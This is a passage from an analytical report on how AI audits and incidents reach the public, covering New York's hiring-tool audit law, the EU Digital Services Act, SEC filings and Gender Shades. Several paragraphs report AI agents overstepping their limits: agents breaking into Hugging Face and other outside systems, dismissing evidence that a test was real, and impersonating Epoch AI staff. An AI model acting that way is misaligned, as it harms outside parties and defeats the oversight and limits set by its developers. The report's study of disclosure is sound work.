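An employer with no posted audit might therefore have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding an audit with bad results. Wright and colleagues could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law, and they call this lack of public knowledge "null compliance".

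In Dye's model, too, outsiders can't be sure whether a finding exists. A compulsory yearly audit should avoid this problem, but in New York outsiders could be sure there was a finding only if the employer had admitted to using a covered tool.

Some evidence suggests that employers withheld the worse results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But staff at audit firms told researchers on a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

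Employers can also have a financial incentive not to publish. The top fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year. Posting a ratio of 0.6 could help bring about a discrimination case that costs far more, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the employer to risk the fine.

Some employers avoided having to publish or withhold findings by not using AI hiring tools in New York. One told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Others stopped using them altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because no law makes employers publish the biases of their human recruiters.

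### What the posted audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had posted one.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which suggests that employers don't hide every bad result. But each audit contains many ratios, and a low ratio is more likely to occur by chance when the group of applicants is small.

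Many of the figures meant little. In 83% of the audits, the employer or vendor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it did not know this for most of them. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a healthy ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants have not given their sex. If all 50 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's pass rate is 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If all 50 are women whom the tool passed, the ratio rises to about 1.27. In general, when *s* of *n* known members of a group pass and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true pass rate lies between

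*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the posted audits that gave the number of applicants whose group was unknown. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants were spread across the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

Other problems came from what the law allowed. An employer could post an audit that pooled data from many users of the same tool, even if little or none of the data was its own. Auditors could use invented test data when real data were scarce, and at least one audit scored imaginary applicants with a random number generator. Such an audit provides almost no information about how the tool treats real applicants.

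DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of how the city enforced its AI hiring law over the first two years. City officials had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff rang the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. Enforcement depended on complaints, so this left the city with few complaints to investigate. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the city agreed to most of the recommended changes, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

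The city had expected applicants to act on the audits. But when Wright and colleagues had students look for them, the students clicked through an average of 19 web pages per employer and often ran out of time. None of the audits they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. For a public default to work, an official would need to read the reports, or a journalist or researcher would need a reason to read them.

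### A fixed list of platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act avoided New York's problem of deciding who has to publish. It requires yearly audits of "very large" online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these platforms and publishes the list, so a platform cannot quietly decide it is exempt, and outsiders know whose report to expect. The audits test compliance with the act's own duties, though *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that laws on both sides of the Atlantic are often vague about what auditing an AI system means.

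Platforms must publish their audit reports but may first remove confidential information and details that would weaken the service's security. A platform that removes anything must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator and explain each removal. Illinois has no such requirement, although developers will also redact their own audits under its law. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which for the largest companies is thousands of times the Illinois maximum of $3 million.

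### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Audits happen every year, but an incident becomes public only if someone notices it and decides to report it publicly. In two of the best-known cases of 2026, the people who noticed and reported the incidents did not work for the developer.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. That disclosure led OpenAI to recognise the intruders as its own agents. A private warning would have identified the source only if Hugging Face, or an official it confided in, had thought to ask OpenAI. A regulator could also have found the source without publication by asking every frontier developer in confidence.

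Confidential reporting schemes in aviation depend on a pilot knowing that he has made a mistake, such as misreading a clearance. OpenAI could not have reported this intrusion, publicly or privately, until it knew that its agents were responsible. A promise of confidentiality does not help a company discover this sooner, and neither does a penalty for late reporting if the deadline is counted from the discovery.

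In the wiki episode, outside researchers and Reuters also revealed the agents' messages on the German site before OpenAI's disclosure. Unlike Hugging Face, a small website may have no security team to notice unusual visitors, let alone trace them to an AI company.

OpenAI issued its promised disclosure framework in September, along with six reports of concerning behaviour. The reports are a real addition to the public record, because outsiders could not see most of what happens inside the company. But OpenAI decides what to report under the framework, and nobody outside can tell whether the six reports cover nearly all of the cases or a small fraction.

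Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had found the incidents itself, but months after they happened. By the company's account, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. Other testers could use both findings immediately by checking whether their own test systems were cut off from the internet and whether their agents would notice if they weren't.

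Those lessons did not prevent the October episode in which Trajectory Labs' agents impersonated Epoch AI's staff. The evaluators had been able to read several public reports of OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents for weeks. Other evaluators may have read the same reports and fixed their systems without anyone hearing of it, so one repeat doesn't show that publication is useless. But it gives some reason to doubt the break-even example's assumption that a public report prevents an average of 0.9 repeats.

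These cases are weak evidence about whether publicity makes companies more secretive. OpenAI and Anthropic both published more after the Hugging Face affair, the opposite of what defenders of confidentiality feared, but both were under pressure from reporters and legislators who already knew where to look. If another developer's agents had broken into a system that summer and the victim had not noticed, that developer would not appear in this record.

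### 1,901 incidents and the companies' financial filings

Companies registered with the SEC have a legal duty to tell investors about "material" risks, including those from AI. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a company that misleads investors can be held liable. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether this duty makes AI harms public.

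They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, along with 18,229 filings from 328 of the companies involved. An AI model labelled each incident with one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws, and did the same for the passages in the filings that disclosed an AI risk. A second model independently labelled a tenth of the incidents and all the passages in which the first had found a risk. On samples of 100, a human's labels agreed closely with the first model's. Suitable filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. The table shows whether the company had mentioned the incident's type of risk.

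| | Mentioned before the incident | Not mentioned before |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentioned at the next filing** | 845 | 99 |
| **Not mentioned at the next filing** | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not mention before or after the incident. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about. But the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings did not mention this type of risk.

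The filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. To check whether this gap only reflected which companies disclose most, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. Companies had given advance warning of 29% of the harms to society in the shuffled data, compared with 1% in the real data. The most likely explanation is that a crash or a data leak costs the company money, while no one in particular can sue a company for leaving the public worse informed.

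Even the 67% overstates how much companies disclosed, because a vague sentence about the right type of risk counts as a match. Companies mentioned the relevant risk both times for 845 incidents. After most of these, they left the wording unchanged (378 cases) or changed it without adding anything about that risk (368). Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, fewer than 2%. People who relied on the filings would know that AI can go wrong at Meta or Alphabet but would seldom learn about actual incidents there.

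The share of incidents with no matching risk in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become more candid, or they may just be adding more boilerplate. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began listing cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

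The study has some large gaps. The databases depend on news coverage, so they miss incidents that reporters missed. Private companies don't file with the SEC, which leaves out OpenAI, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. A company that doesn't mention an incident in its filings may also be acting legally. Allmendinger and colleagues could not see what each incident cost, so they can't say whether a company left out something material or had nothing material to report.

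The result also limits how far the mining example applies to AI, because Congress specified which citations and orders mine owners must include in their financial reports. AI companies have only a general duty to disclose what investors need to know, and they judge for themselves what that includes. Almost no single incident is large enough to affect Alphabet's share price. An AI rule modelled on the mining one would have to list the events companies must report, however small the financial cost.

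### How far the older record carries over

A reliable estimate of the average effect of publishing AI audits is unlikely, because there are so few companies to compare. The face analysis comparison had five, and there are hardly more frontier developers. With so few, one company's unrelated decision to retrain a model could look like an effect of publicity. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants when it introduced grade cards, and researchers still argued for years about the effect.

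Rivals are easier to test side by side when there are few of them. Gender Shades tested three competitors at once and named them all, so that an improvement by one would put pressure on the others.

The companies in Gender Shades and the employers in New York responded very differently to publicity, and the reason seems to be who controlled the test. Anyone with an account could measure Microsoft's error rates again, so the company could get a better result only by improving its software. A New York employer could redefine its tool, withhold the audit or take the report down. Frontier developers are in both positions. Outsiders can test the models they sell, within limits, and publish the results. Models used only in-house are more like the hiring tools, because outsiders can examine them only if the company or the law allows it.

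The effect of publishing findings also depends on who reads them. A diner can respond to a bad inspection by eating elsewhere, and a welder can respond by asking for a guardrail. New York's law relied on job applicants, who seldom have enough offers to turn one down over an impact ratio of 0.7. Employers worried more about lawyers for rejected applicants, and could protect themselves by publishing less. Frontier developers' readers include investors, insurers, large customers and legislators, who have more power than a job applicant and more patience for a long report. Some of them will also be looking for grounds to sue, so developers will be tempted to say little too.

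AI findings are harder to compare than restaurant scores, even when the law supplies a formula. New York defines an impact ratio as a group's pass rate divided by that of the most successful group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. If auditors apply even a set formula differently, readers should be wary of comparing two verdicts on whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Gender Shades avoided this inconsistency by testing every product on the same photographs.

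Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. All three products in Gender Shades had been replaced by the end of June 2018, less than five months after the *Times* article. Restaurants can change as quickly, but their inspectors return and put up new cards. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The reports often had no version number, so nobody could tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool or a different set of applicants. Some employers posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy.

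The remedies take little effort: a version number and a date on every report, a public archive that companies can't edit, and a second test after the company says it has fixed the problem. Raji and Buolamwini could measure the improvement only because they ran the same test twice. They also withheld the photographs from the companies between tests. This did not fully prevent a company from training its software to pass, since IBM built its own version of the test. Still, their experience is a good reason for AI auditors to publish their results in full but withhold some of the test questions.
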